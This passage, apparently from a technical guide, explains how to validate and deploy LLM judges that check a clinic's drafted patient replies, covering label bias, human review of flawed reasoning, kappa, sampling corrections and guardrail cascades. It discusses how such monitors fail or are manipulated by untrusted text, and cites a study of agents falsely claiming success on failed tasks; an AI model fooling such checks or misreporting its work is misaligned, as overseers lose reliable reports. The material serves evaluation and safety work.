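The structured prompt did reasonably well without labels, but when labels were added, the judges started finding differences between near-identical texts. Baseline judges always picked one summary over the other. They chose the first summary 46% to 55% of the time without labels and 75% to 100% of the time with the original labels.

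It is less clear how the labels influenced the judges. If the judges preferred text because it was labeled as written by an LLM, swapping the labels should have moved their choices to the other summary. But baseline judges still chose the first one 75% to 100% of the time. Tapwal and colleagues say in one place that the judges resisted the false labels and in another that they followed them. The safer conclusion is that adding labels changed the verdicts.

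To measure effects on the explanations, the researchers looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same and compared the explanations with and without labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding and calculated:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

This measure is 0 for identical embeddings and 1 for opposite ones. The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 is suspiciously high, because it would mean that explanations of the same verdict on the same texts pointed in nearly opposite directions. The figure might instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the study also defines. Even a correct figure would be hard to interpret, since rewording an explanation doesn't make it unfaithful.

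For a second, more direct measure, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text and counted explanations whose language matched that cue, such as those praising the padding as detail. The shares were 30% to 55% with the baseline prompt, 48% to 70% with structured criteria and 15% to 26% with Proof-Before-Preference. Making one summary sound more confident produced a similar pattern. A list of criteria can therefore make a justification look more rigorous while giving the judge more ways to rationalise a preference.

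This test can't show that locking the evidence first produces a good error detector, though the approach looks promising. A judge that always answered "tie" would have been perfectly cue-invariant and right about nearly every pair. Likewise, an evaluator that never flagged a draft would never be swayed by a model name. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries, report no confidence intervals, and describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

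The simplest protection for the clinic is to leave out information the evaluator doesn't need. If the prompt doesn't contain the model's name, the name can't affect the label. If the prompt has to include a cue, such as the patient's age, one call could collect quotations and a second could assign the label from those alone. The cue might still influence which quotations the first call selects, so the clinic would need to repeat the test on the whole team.

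### How people read the reasons

A faithful justification helps only if the reader notices when it is wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 crowdworkers and later expanded the study with newer models. Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had started with sound reasoning and, in most cases, added one error by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction, or inserting a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text.

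Participants reported an error in 69% of the contradictory explanations and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the missing steps too obvious to state.

The results depended heavily on the verdict. Half the participants saw a verdict that matched the benchmark's label, and half saw the opposite verdict. Trust was measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

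| Reasoning | Error reported, matching verdict | Error reported, opposite verdict | Trust, matching verdict | Trust, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

When the verdict was wrong, participants mostly became readier to report an error, without getting much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. They reported more errors in flawed reasoning, but also far more in sound reasoning. After subtracting those false alarms, the score for omissions falls from 27 points with a matching verdict to 21 with an opposite one, and the scores for the other two error types rise by only four points each.

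Trust followed the verdict even more closely. People trusted an explanation with an invented detail and a matching verdict more (3.02) than a sound explanation with the opposite verdict (1.97). Across the study, trust and agreement with the verdict had a correlation of 0.82. These results don't prove that agreement made people less careful, and Park and colleagues don't claim that it did.

A confident tone had a smaller effect. Participants reported errors in 50% of explanations with hedged wording, 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording, while their trust hardly changed. These figures seem to include the sound explanations, since the average for flawed ones alone would be about 58%, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The effect was clearest for omissions, though. A clinic loses nothing by removing "clearly" and "without doubt" from its flags.

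Crowdworkers judging moral scenarios are a poor stand-in for clinicians reading about their own patients, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, a clinician who already thinks the draft about the calf is fine may dismiss a sound justification for the flag. If she agrees with the flag, she may accept a justification that contains an invented symptom and edit the draft accordingly. In both cases it would help to show her the patient's own sentence beside the part of the draft in question, because she can judge those without trusting the evaluator's account.

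Omissions in the justification are particularly dangerous. Suppose the man's record shows that a scan this morning ruled out a clot. A justification that mentions only the swelling contains no false statement, and every quotation in it would pass a check, but it omits the most important fact.

Models also have trouble catching omissions, and how many they catch depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Park and colleagues asked a model only whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of omissions. Defining the three error types in the prompt raised this to 79%, with false alarms unchanged at 20%. Telling the model specifically to look for missing premises raised it to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. If one justification in ten left out something important, about 30% of the second prompt's flags would be correct, compared with 17% of the third's. A second pass should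 therefore include the definitions, but a clinic should be wary of telling the model to look specifically for missing premises.

### A scoring sheet

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) scores each verdict and its explanation separately, to catch correct verdicts that rest on poor reasoning. Human raters can do the same for an evaluator team. The last column below shows scores for an invented justification for the swollen-calf draft: "The patient wrote that his calf 'has been swollen since yesterday', and he has a fever. The protocol requires an ambulance for new calf swelling after surgery, but the draft only advises rest." The label, "Missed Escalation of Care", is correct.

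| Item | How to score it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | Do all of them appear word for word in the source? | Yes |
| Facts | How many statements about the patient or draft are wrong or missing from the record? | One, the fever |
| Rules | Does it state the rule fairly, overstate it or add to it? | Overstates it |
| Support | If everything in it were true, would it meet the code's definition fully, partly or not at all? | Fully |
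| Missing evidence | Does it leave out anything in the record that would change the finding? | No |
| Usefulness | Would it lead the clinician to make the right correction? | No, she might send an ambulance |

The raters shouldn't know whether the physician agreed with the label, since that could bias their other scores. They also shouldn't add the item scores together, because a genuine quotation doesn't compensate for an invented fever. When they are unsure between two scores, they can follow the rule in *Verifiable by Construction* and choose the less favourable one.

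It also makes sense to score one item for the whole batch before starting the next. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) points to research on halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others, and to similar effects in LLM judges. At least two people should score the same justifications, so the clinic can measure their agreement as it does for labels. Raters can't judge faithfulness from the text, so it isn't on the sheet. The clinic has to test it by changing the cues and running the team again.

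## Validating the team against human labels

Before a clinic relies on its evaluator team, it has to check how often the team's labels match those of people who know the subject. The clinic draws a sample of drafts and has at least two people label it without seeing the team's verdicts. It then measures how well those people agree with each other, scores the team against their labels, and gives an uncertainty interval for each score. It repeats these steps when a model changes. A mistake in an early step carries over into every later figure.

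### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the drafts the team will check, with the same drafting model, the same specialties and recent dates. It should exclude drafts that the designers used to write the error codes or adjust the prompts, because the team will score too well on those. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, used separate data to refine and test a judge for an assistant that answers surgical patients' questions at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Two physicians put 132 simulated questions to the assistant, and the researchers used the results to refine the judge's prompt. They then froze the prompt and ran the judge on 1,285 exchanges with 112 real patients.

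In a random sample, every draft has the same chance of selection, so the rates in the sample estimate the rates in the traffic. But random samples contain few errors. A clinic can find more errors with the same effort if it labels a larger share of the flagged drafts than of the unflagged ones. The results from this *enriched* sample are misleading until the clinic corrects for the uneven sampling, so it has to record how many drafts were in each group.

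Planted errors can be easier to recognise than natural ones, so planting them in sound drafts may not be a good way to get enough examples. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a judge must identify the step or agent that caused a failure. One of them, AFTraj, mixes 108 planted failures with 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that used only the words of one step at a time each got 82 of the 163 right. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the planted failures and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. A test with only planted failures would therefore have favoured the classifier, despite its poor results on natural ones. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in the set was planted.

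Training an evaluator on planted errors is even riskier. In another benchmark, the planting method left no written reasoning after the faulty step. Two small models trained on the benchmark's labels found at least 99.7% of the errors, but their detection rates fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

### Labelling it blind

The people who label the sample shouldn't see the team's verdicts, each other's labels or, if possible, the name of the model that wrote the draft. A physician who knows that the team flagged the reply about the swollen calf will probably read it more suspiciously, which would raise the team's score without making its verdicts any more accurate.

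In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) took sensible precautions when validating VERA-MH, a test in which an LLM judge rates how safely chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Six licensed clinicians trained on the scoring guide. Three of them then rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions of safety, without knowing which chatbot had taken part. The researchers rotated the raters and measured agreement after every 30 conversations, which would have shown whether the raters' standards were drifting apart.

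A clinic also has to decide what information the labellers may see. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an Apple test of agents that use images and software tools, the human annotators received exactly the same information as the LLM judges. This fairly tests how well a judge uses the information it has. But if neither the team nor the physician receives this morning's scan, they can agree on a flag that the scan would have ruled out. To catch such errors, the physician could first label the draft from the team's inputs, then open the full record and note whether her label changes.

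The clinic needs a rule for choosing the reference label when labellers disagree. Bentley and colleagues used the rating that at least two of the three clinicians had chosen. At the Mayo Clinic, two physicians classified each exchange separately, discussed any they disagreed on, and brought in a third physician if necessary. Either method works, but the clinic should keep the original labels, because labels settled in discussion don't show how often the labellers agreed independently. The original disagreements also show which codes need clearer definitions.

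### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who approve nearly every draft will agree nearly all the time, whatever their skill. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did.

MM-ToolSandBox shows how much difference the correction can make. In this test, one LLM plays the user who gives the agent its task, and a second, the user judge, decides whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. One person labelled 100 runs for comparison.

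| | Judge: plausible | Judge: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: plausible | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Person: failed | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

They agree on 73 + 4 = 77 runs. By chance, both would choose "plausible" on 0.90 × 0.79 = 71.1% of runs and "failed" on 0.10 × 0.21 = 2.1%, which makes 73.2% in total.

κ = (0.770 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732) = 0.14

The judge is therefore only slightly better than random labelling. It caught four of the ten failures, and 17 of its 21 flags were false alarms. If it had approved every run, it would have agreed with the person 90% of the time, but its kappa would have been zero.

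Ma and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of failures. Rarity does lower kappa. This table shows the effect for the clinic's hypothetical evaluator from earlier, with sensitivity fixed at 80% and specificity at 90%.

| Base rate of errors | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 89% | 0.53 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.21 |

But the rarity of failures explains only a small part of the user judge's result. With its sensitivity of 40% and specificity of 81%, the judge would reach a kappa of only 0.21 even if half the runs were failures. The 40% is uncertain because it is based on only ten failures. A difference in strictness may explain more. The judge failed a run if the simulated user broke any one of four criteria, including natural conversation, whereas the human annotator accepted mildly unnatural conversation.

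Ma and colleagues also removed the runs that the user judge had failed and found that the ranking of the tested agents held. This is weak reassurance, because removing those runs from the labelled sample would still leave six implausible users among 79 runs, lowering their share only from 10% to 7.6%.

### Why some tasks produce more agreement

The same project also has an agent judge, which decides whether the agent completed its task. Three experts labelled 100 runs, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict on 86% of them, with a kappa of 0.71. The raw agreement was only nine points above the user judge's, but chance accounted for much less of it because about 44% of these runs were successes.

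In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to classifying errors. An LLM read records of agents' wrong answers to academic problems and decided whether each of 17 error codes applied. The researchers compared its labels with two people's labels on 42 records.

| | What the judge decides | Human labels | Judge's agreement with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, user judge | Did the simulated user behave plausibly? | One person | 77%, κ = 0.14 |
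| Ma and colleagues, agent judge | Did the agent complete the task? | Majority of three, who agreed at κ = 0.78 | 86%, κ = 0.71 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Which of 17 errors occurred? | Two people, who agreed on 86.8% of labels | 88.0% |
| Bentley and colleagues | How safe was the chatbot on five dimensions? | Majority of three, who agreed at α = 0.77 | α = 0.81 |
| Collaco and colleagues | Was the question in scope, and was the reply right? | Two physicians, with disagreements settled | 93.1%, κ = 0.85 |

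(Krippendorff's α uses the same scale as kappa but also handles more than two raters.)

The Mayo Clinic's judge had the easiest task in several respects. It received approved clinical guidance along with the patient's question, and its prompt was a decision tree with rules for borderline cases. Some incorrect replies were also easy to recognise, because "incorrect" included cases where the assistant couldn't find an answer. The judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge could have made the same mistakes as the assistant, but these would have counted as errors when its labels were compared with the physicians' labels.

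AlphaDiana's labellers had much less to guide them. To apply the code "premature commitment", for example, they had to decide whether an agent had stopped while something essential remained unresolved. Several codes can also apply to the same record. The two labellers disagreed on about one label in eight, and the LLM did about as well as a third person would have.

AlphaDiana's percentages also overstate reliability for the rarer codes. If two people each apply a code to half the records, 86.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.74. If they each apply it to 15% of the records, chance alone gives 74.5% agreement, and the same 86.8% corresponds to a kappa of 0.48. A clinic should calculate agreement separately for each code that matters, because an average over all 59 would mostly reflect how often everyone leaves out the rare ones.

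As with RAEC, disagreement among human raters limits what a validation can show. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study disagreed in about a quarter of comparisons. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the best and worst ratings on the scale.

The judge in that study agreed with the majority rating at an α of 0.81, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77. This doesn't mean the judge was better than the clinicians, because the majority rating is steadier than any one clinician's. When the researchers treated the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, the overall α was 0.76, so it behaved much like another clinician, which is still a good result.

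### Scoring the most serious errors

Overall agreement gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a dangerous one. Bentley and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity to "high potential for harm", the rating for behaviour such as ignoring a user's suicidal statements or failing to offer crisis resources. A majority of the clinicians gave this rating 106 times. Of the four LLMs tested as judges, GPT-5.2 matched 90 of these ratings (84.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 82 (77.4%).

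Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement with the clinicians, with an α of 0.82 compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.2, but it also missed the most cases of dangerous behaviour, 24 compared with 16. A difference of eight ratings could easily be chance, and the clinicians themselves were probably split on some of the missed cases. But a clinic that chose its judge by α alone wouldn't see this difference.

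MM-ToolSandBox has a clearer example. Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba, agreed with the experts slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did (kappa 0.74 vs. 0.71). But Qwen approved ten of the 56 failed runs, while Claude approved two. Claude was more often too strict, rejecting 12 of the 44 successful runs compared with Qwen's three. Ma and colleagues chose Claude because they preferred to underestimate the agents rather than overestimate them. A clinic looking for missed escalations would probably make the same choice, as long as its clinicians can handle the extra flags.

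Collaco and colleagues treat a correct output as the positive case, as Nie and colleagues do with their proof checker, so their "specificity" of 90.2% is the judge's sensitivity to errors. The judge caught 322 of the 357 incorrect replies. It also flagged 50 replies that the physicians considered correct, so 87% of its flags were right.

The clinic should also compare its team with rules that require no skill, such as flagging everything or nothing. Xu and Gao found that this can expose a poor choice of measure. On Aegis, a benchmark that asks which agents in a group made mistakes, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on a version of F1 that pools all the labels, while a program that blamed every agent scored 49.2%. Their exact-match scores were much further apart, at 20.7% and 1.5%. An evaluator that assigns too many codes can similarly get a reasonable F1 score, so it makes sense to report exact-match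 agreement as well.

### Correcting for an enriched sample

Suppose the clinic's team has checked 10,000 drafts and flagged 2,000 of them (20%). Physicians label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged drafts, chosen at random.

| | Labelled | Found to be wrong | All drafts | Estimated number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 30 (60%) | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 10 (20%) | 8,000 | 1,600 |

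The physicians found 40 faulty drafts, of which the team had flagged 30, so its sensitivity looks like 75%. But each labelled draft in the first row stands for 40 drafts, and each one in the second row stands for 160. The ten missed errors therefore represent 1,600, and the true estimate is 1,200 / (1,200 + 1,600), or 43%. In general, if *f* is the share of drafts flagged, *p*₁ the error rate among flagged drafts and *p*₀ the error rate among unflagged ones:

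sensitivity = *f* *p*₁ / (*f* *p*₁ + (1 − *f*) *p*₀)

Specificity, by contrast, rises from 67% (40 of 60) in the sample to 89% (6,400 of 7,200) after weighting. The base rate of errors is 28%, compared with 40% in the sample. Only the positive predictive value, 60%, needs no correction, because it depends on flagged drafts alone.

If the unflagged drafts in RAEC's physician-reviewed sample were typical of the rest, the same correction would lower RAEC's per-message sensitivity from 51–63% to roughly 31–43%.

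Once the clinic has the corrected figures, it can estimate the error rate in later months from the flags alone. The formula is the one given earlier for working back to the base rate, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction. For the 10,000 drafts it gives:

*b* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.200 + 0.889 − 1) / (0.429 + 0.889 − 1) = 0.28

The uncorrected figures of 75% and 67% would give an error rate of minus 32%. An impossible result is a useful warning, but uncorrected figures can also give a wrong rate between 0 and 100%, which looks no different from a right one.

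The formula also magnifies small changes in the share of flagged drafts when the team is weak. The denominator here is 0.32, so a rise in that share from 20% to 23% would raise the estimated error rate from 28% to 37%. The formula magnifies random variation in the share by the same factor of about three.

### Attaching intervals

The corrected sensitivity of 43% is imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval of 29% to 58%, because it relies on ten errors found among 50 unflagged drafts. About six-sevenths of the uncertainty (measured as variance on a log scale) comes from the unflagged group, so labelling more unflagged drafts would help most. Labelling 200 instead of 50 would narrow the interval to between 34% and 52% if the error rates stayed the same. The intervals for individual codes are even wider because the sample contains few examples of each.

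Drafts to the same patient are not independent, because they share a medical history and often a topic. The standard bootstrap method can account for this by drawing patients at random from the sample, with replacement, and keeping all of each patient's drafts together. A program recalculates the sensitivity for each of a few thousand such draws and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the sample is enriched, the program must also keep each draft's weight. Bentley and colleagues did the equivalent by resampling whole conversations. Collaco and colleagues treated all 1,285 exchanges as independent, although each patient contributed about 11 on average, so their interval for the share of incorrect replies caught, 87% to 93%, is probably a little too narrow.

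### When judges agree only with each other

Several LLM judges can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement is a risky substitute for expensive human labels. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) gives an example. It withdraws the claim, made in its first version (a preprint of June 2026), that wrong facts spread between LLM agents when each one reads everything the others write.

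In the experiments, three agents planned a trip together, and one agent's instructions named the wrong destination. An LLM judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the true facts. In a later, unpublished round of the work, the average share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 when the agents exchanged no messages to 0.554 when they read one another's full outputs, so the wrong destination appeared to be spreading.

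But the judge also flagged statements that only reported the mistake, for example by noting that the booking listed one city and the task another. Three judges from different vendors then relabelled 1,832 saved outputs and separated what each agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. The rise disappeared for asserted facts, with a difference of −0.021 (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). When Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong fact, as the original judge had, the three judges' labels again showed a rise, of 0.200, and agreed with the original judge's labels at a kappa of 0.71.

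Several judges agreed fairly well with one another, but they were answering the wrong question. The same could happen at the clinic. Suppose a draft reads, "You mention stopping your blood thinner, but your care plan says to continue it." An evaluator told to flag anything that conflicts with the record might flag the first half, and three more evaluators with the same instruction might do the same. A physician would see at once that the draft is correcting the patient.

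People have not yet checked the new labels either, although the three judges agreed on them at a kappa of 0.76. Human labels for 120 of the outputs are still pending. The main result also comes from only ten trials with full sharing, and some later trials with other judges showed a small rise in asserted errors. Rodrigues could not re-score the June experiments because only the judge's summaries had been saved, which is a good reason for a clinic to store every draft along with the team's verdict.

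Consistency over repeated runs is no substitute for human labels either, because a judge can repeat the same errors in every run, just as the judges on a panel can share errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost the same ratings in five runs over the suicide-risk conversations (α = 0.97), although it had missed 24 of the 106 most serious ratings.

### After a change of model

A validation applies to one evaluator team and one source of drafts. If the clinic changes the team's model or prompts, it can run the new version on the drafts that physicians have already labelled. In the enriched sample above, each draft keeps its original weight of 40 or 160, even if the new version flags different drafts.

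If the clinic changes the drafting model, the old labels are not enough, because the new model may make mistakes that the team is better or worse at spotting. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this problem with coding agents. A "frozen" judge stays the same while the system it evaluates changes. The study compared 20 pairs of successive configurations of one agent on 250 software problems. The reference labels came from running each project's tests, and three LLM judges assessed the same code without running it.

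In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, a detectable part of the judge's error in comparing the two versions came from treating them differently. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone seemed to show an improvement that the test results could not confirm. The judges also accepted more faulty code from the more capable agents, even after allowing for differences between tasks. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, though on the same 250 problems. Better systems may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If so, a clinic that upgrades its drafting model can expect its team's sensitivity to fall.

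Correcting the new scores with the old error rates can make things worse. Suppose the clinic measured 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on its old drafts, of which 10% were faulty. The new model's drafts are also faulty 10% of the time, but its omissions are subtler, and the team catches only 60% of them. The share of flagged drafts falls from 17% to 15%. Using the old rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula turns this into an error rate of 7.1%, and the clinic concludes that the new model has cut errors by nearly a third, when nothing has improved. For a true error rate *b*, the mistake in the estimate is:

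(change in sensitivity × *b* + change in false-alarm rate × (1 − *b*)) / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

In the example, the mistake is (−0.20 × 0.10) / 0.70, or −2.9 percentage points. It is larger when the original team is weaker, because the denominator is smaller. In Li's data, reusing the old version's error rates raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The size of the increase is uncertain, since the ratio of the two errors was undefined in about a quarter of the bootstrap samples. The reference labels are also imperfect, because code can pass its tests and still be wrong. An independent human review of the code is still pending.

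The medical and tool-use studies show similar signs. In the suicide-risk study, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, though each figure comes from only 30 conversations. In MM-ToolSandBox, the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher. The same Qwen judge had the best kappa against the experts.

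Li recommends a *paired audit*, in which people label both versions' outputs on the same tasks. For the clinic, the old and new models would each draft replies to the same patient messages, and physicians would label the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. The team's verdicts can supplement these labels but can't replace many of them. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed Li's interval by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would have.

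## Running the team before an output is released

Validation shows how often the team is wrong. To use the team as a guardrail, the clinic also has to decide where the check runs, how long it may take, what a flag triggers, and what happens when an evaluator doesn't return a result.

### Where the check sits

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from an application to LLMs. Its *LLM-as-a-Judge* guardrail can run a judge model before, during or after the main model call. Before or during the call, the judge evaluates only the user's request. Running it during the call saves time because the two models work in parallel, and the gateway discards the reply if the judge rejects the request. But only a check after the call can find the missing warning in the draft about the swollen calf.

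Chat systems often display a reply while the model is still writing it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library can check these replies in chunks, and NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* describes a setting that shows each chunk to the user either before or after the check. Showing it first is faster, but the user may read part of a bad reply before the guardrail stops it. Checking in chunks doesn't work for omissions, since a needed warning might come in the last sentence. A clinic that wants to catch missed escalations has to hold back the whole reply until it has been checked, which is easy with portal messages.

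If an agent sends emails or changes records, the check has to run before each action, because a check on the final message comes too late. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that Uber runs on the user's message and the agent's final reply, and they acknowledge that it doesn't inspect the actions in between.

Wherever they run, evaluators read untrusted text, and people can use that text to manipulate their verdicts.

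### What a flag triggers

LiteLLM's judge can block a low-scoring reply or log the score and let the reply through. Other systems remove the offending part or ask the model for a new version. A clinic can also show the draft with a warning or send it to a particular person, such as the nurse on call.

A false alarm does more harm when it triggers a stronger action. A clinician can read a needless warning in a few seconds, but a needless block means she has to write the reply herself. *AI Evals* (hamel.dev) reports that teams treat a guardrail's false alarms as production bugs because users notice them. Blocking therefore makes sense only for codes with a high positive predictive value, with warnings for the rest.

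Automatic rewriting can weaken the check. Suppose the drafting model always leaves out the calf warning, and the team has an independent 80% chance of catching the omission in each draft. If the program allows three attempts and releases the first draft that passes, the faulty reply gets through 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% for a single check. Including the team's justification in the rewrite request should help, since it describes what is missing. Even so, one rewrite is probably enough before a person takes over.

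### When serious errors are rare

Suppose the clinic's team checks 10,000 drafts with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1% of the drafts contain a serious error. It flags 80 of the 100 faulty drafts and 495 of the 9,900 others. The positive predictive value is only 14%, because 80 of the 575 flagged drafts contain a serious error.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found the same problem with LLMs that check academic references for fabricated citations. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the fabricated references but also flagged 41% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were fabricated, only 4% of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% but flagged only 5% of the genuine references, so about 16% of its flags would be right. Giving GPT-5.1 access to reference databases raised its catch rate to 97% but didn't improve the share of its flags that were right, because it tended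 to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it.

A cascade can remove many of the false alarms. A first check that uses little compute runs on every draft, and a second check that uses more runs only on the drafts the first one flags. If the second check keeps 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, 72 true flags and about 50 false ones remain. The positive predictive value rises to 59%, and the sensitivity of the whole cascade falls to 72%.

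The calculation is easier to follow as a ratio. With *b* for the base rate, *s*₁ and *f*₁ for the shares of faulty and error-free drafts that the first check flags, and *s*₂ and *f*₂ for the shares of those flags that the second check keeps:

true flags : false flags = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *s*₁ / *f*₁ × *s*₂ / *f*₂

In the example this is 1/99 × 16 × 9, or about 1.45 true flags for every false one.

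If 72% is too low, the clinic can loosen the first check so that it passes more drafts on to the second.

| | Errors caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Positive predictive value | Drafts that need the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 80 | 495 | 14% | – |
| With the second check | 72 | 50 | 59% | 575 |
| Looser first check (95% sensitivity, 80% specificity), with the second check | 86 | 198 | 30% | 2,075 |

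These figures assume that the second check removes the same share of false alarms from either version of the first. The clinic has to measure *s*₂ and *f*₂ on drafts that the first check has flagged, because the second may wrongly flag the same sound drafts. If it kept half the false flags instead of a tenth, the positive predictive value would reach only 23%.

Kim and colleagues built a different kind of cascade, in which a rule-based program accepts or rejects most references itself and forwards only the uncertain ones to an LLM. The LLM can then find errors that the program couldn't confirm. The program alone caught 82% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of genuine ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the cascade caught 99% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine ones, counting references that neither stage could settle as fabricated. If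 2% of references were fabricated, about 35% of the cascade's flags would be right. Kim and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

### Agents that take many actions

For an agent, false alarms accumulate over a run. If a check has a 0.5% chance of wrongly stopping each action and the alarms are independent, the chance that it stops an error-free run of *n* actions is:

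1 − 0.995^*n*

If each action has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and any alarm stops the run, the check would stop 5% of error-free runs of 10 actions, 39% of runs of 100 and 92% of runs of 500. To stop at most 5% of error-free runs of 100 actions, the false-alarm rate per action must be about 0.05%. A second check that dismisses 90% of false alarms would achieve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a two-stage classifier to check actions, and the next section covers its results.

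Real alarms are unlikely to be independent. If the evaluator always flags the same harmless command, its false alarms will cluster in the runs that use that command, and it will stop fewer runs than if they were independent. The clinic should therefore measure the share of whole runs that the check stops. It also matters whether a flag ends the run or only makes the agent try something else.

### Adding up the delay and the cost

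In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) timed seven LLM judges for a guardrail on the Singapore government's chatbots. The judges took 1.4 to 5.9 seconds per prompt. The table below uses the times for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (1.52 seconds), GPT-5 mini (2.67) and GPT-5.1 (4.04) to estimate the delay for the clinic's 10,000 drafts. The cascade uses Flash-Lite for the first check and GPT-5.1 for the second, with 575 flags as in the earlier example.

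| | Delay, unflagged draft | Delay, flagged draft | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges in sequence | 8.2 s | 8.2 s | 30,000 |
| Three judges in parallel | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | 30,000 |
| Cascade | 1.5 s | 5.6 s | 10,575 |

Running judges in parallel takes at least as long as the slowest judge and costs as much as running them in sequence. The extra judges may also add little accuracy. Le and colleagues tried ten combinations of three judges, and only two did better than the best pair they contained. All five combinations of four did worse than the best trio they contained.

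The cascade's average delay is the first check's time plus the flagged share times the second check's time, or 1.52 + 0.0575 × 4.04 ≈ 1.75 seconds. This average hides the longer wait for escalated drafts, a point *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) makes about cascades in general. If a call to the second model costs ten times as much as a call to the first, checking 10,000 drafts with the cascade costs as much as 15,750 cheap calls, compared with 100,000 for running the expensive model on every draft. The same paper adds that paying a separate model to judge the answers can use up much of the savings.

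The first check can be a simple classifier instead of an LLM. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares ways of detecting agents that claim success on tasks they have failed. A small classifier based on word frequencies took 1.19 milliseconds per case, while an LLM judge took about 4,000. When each flagged 10% of cases, the classifier found 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best LLM judge. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it was suitable for choosing cases to review but not for blocking outputs.

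LLM judges spend much of their time generating text. *RealGuard* (2026) compares two safety classifiers with 8 billion parameters. The one that writes out its reasoning takes 792 milliseconds, while the one that reasons internally takes 57 and is slightly more accurate. Uber's guardrail outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its prompt is the same for every request, so the system can reuse most of the computation. In a test on a single processor, 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds, below the company's limit of 100. Pal and colleagues couldn't meet that limit consistently with models hosted by OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because of network delays.

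A one-word verdict doesn't include an error type or a justification, though. A clinic can still get both by running a fast yes-or-no check on every draft and generating the error code and justification only for flagged drafts. RAEC works roughly this way.

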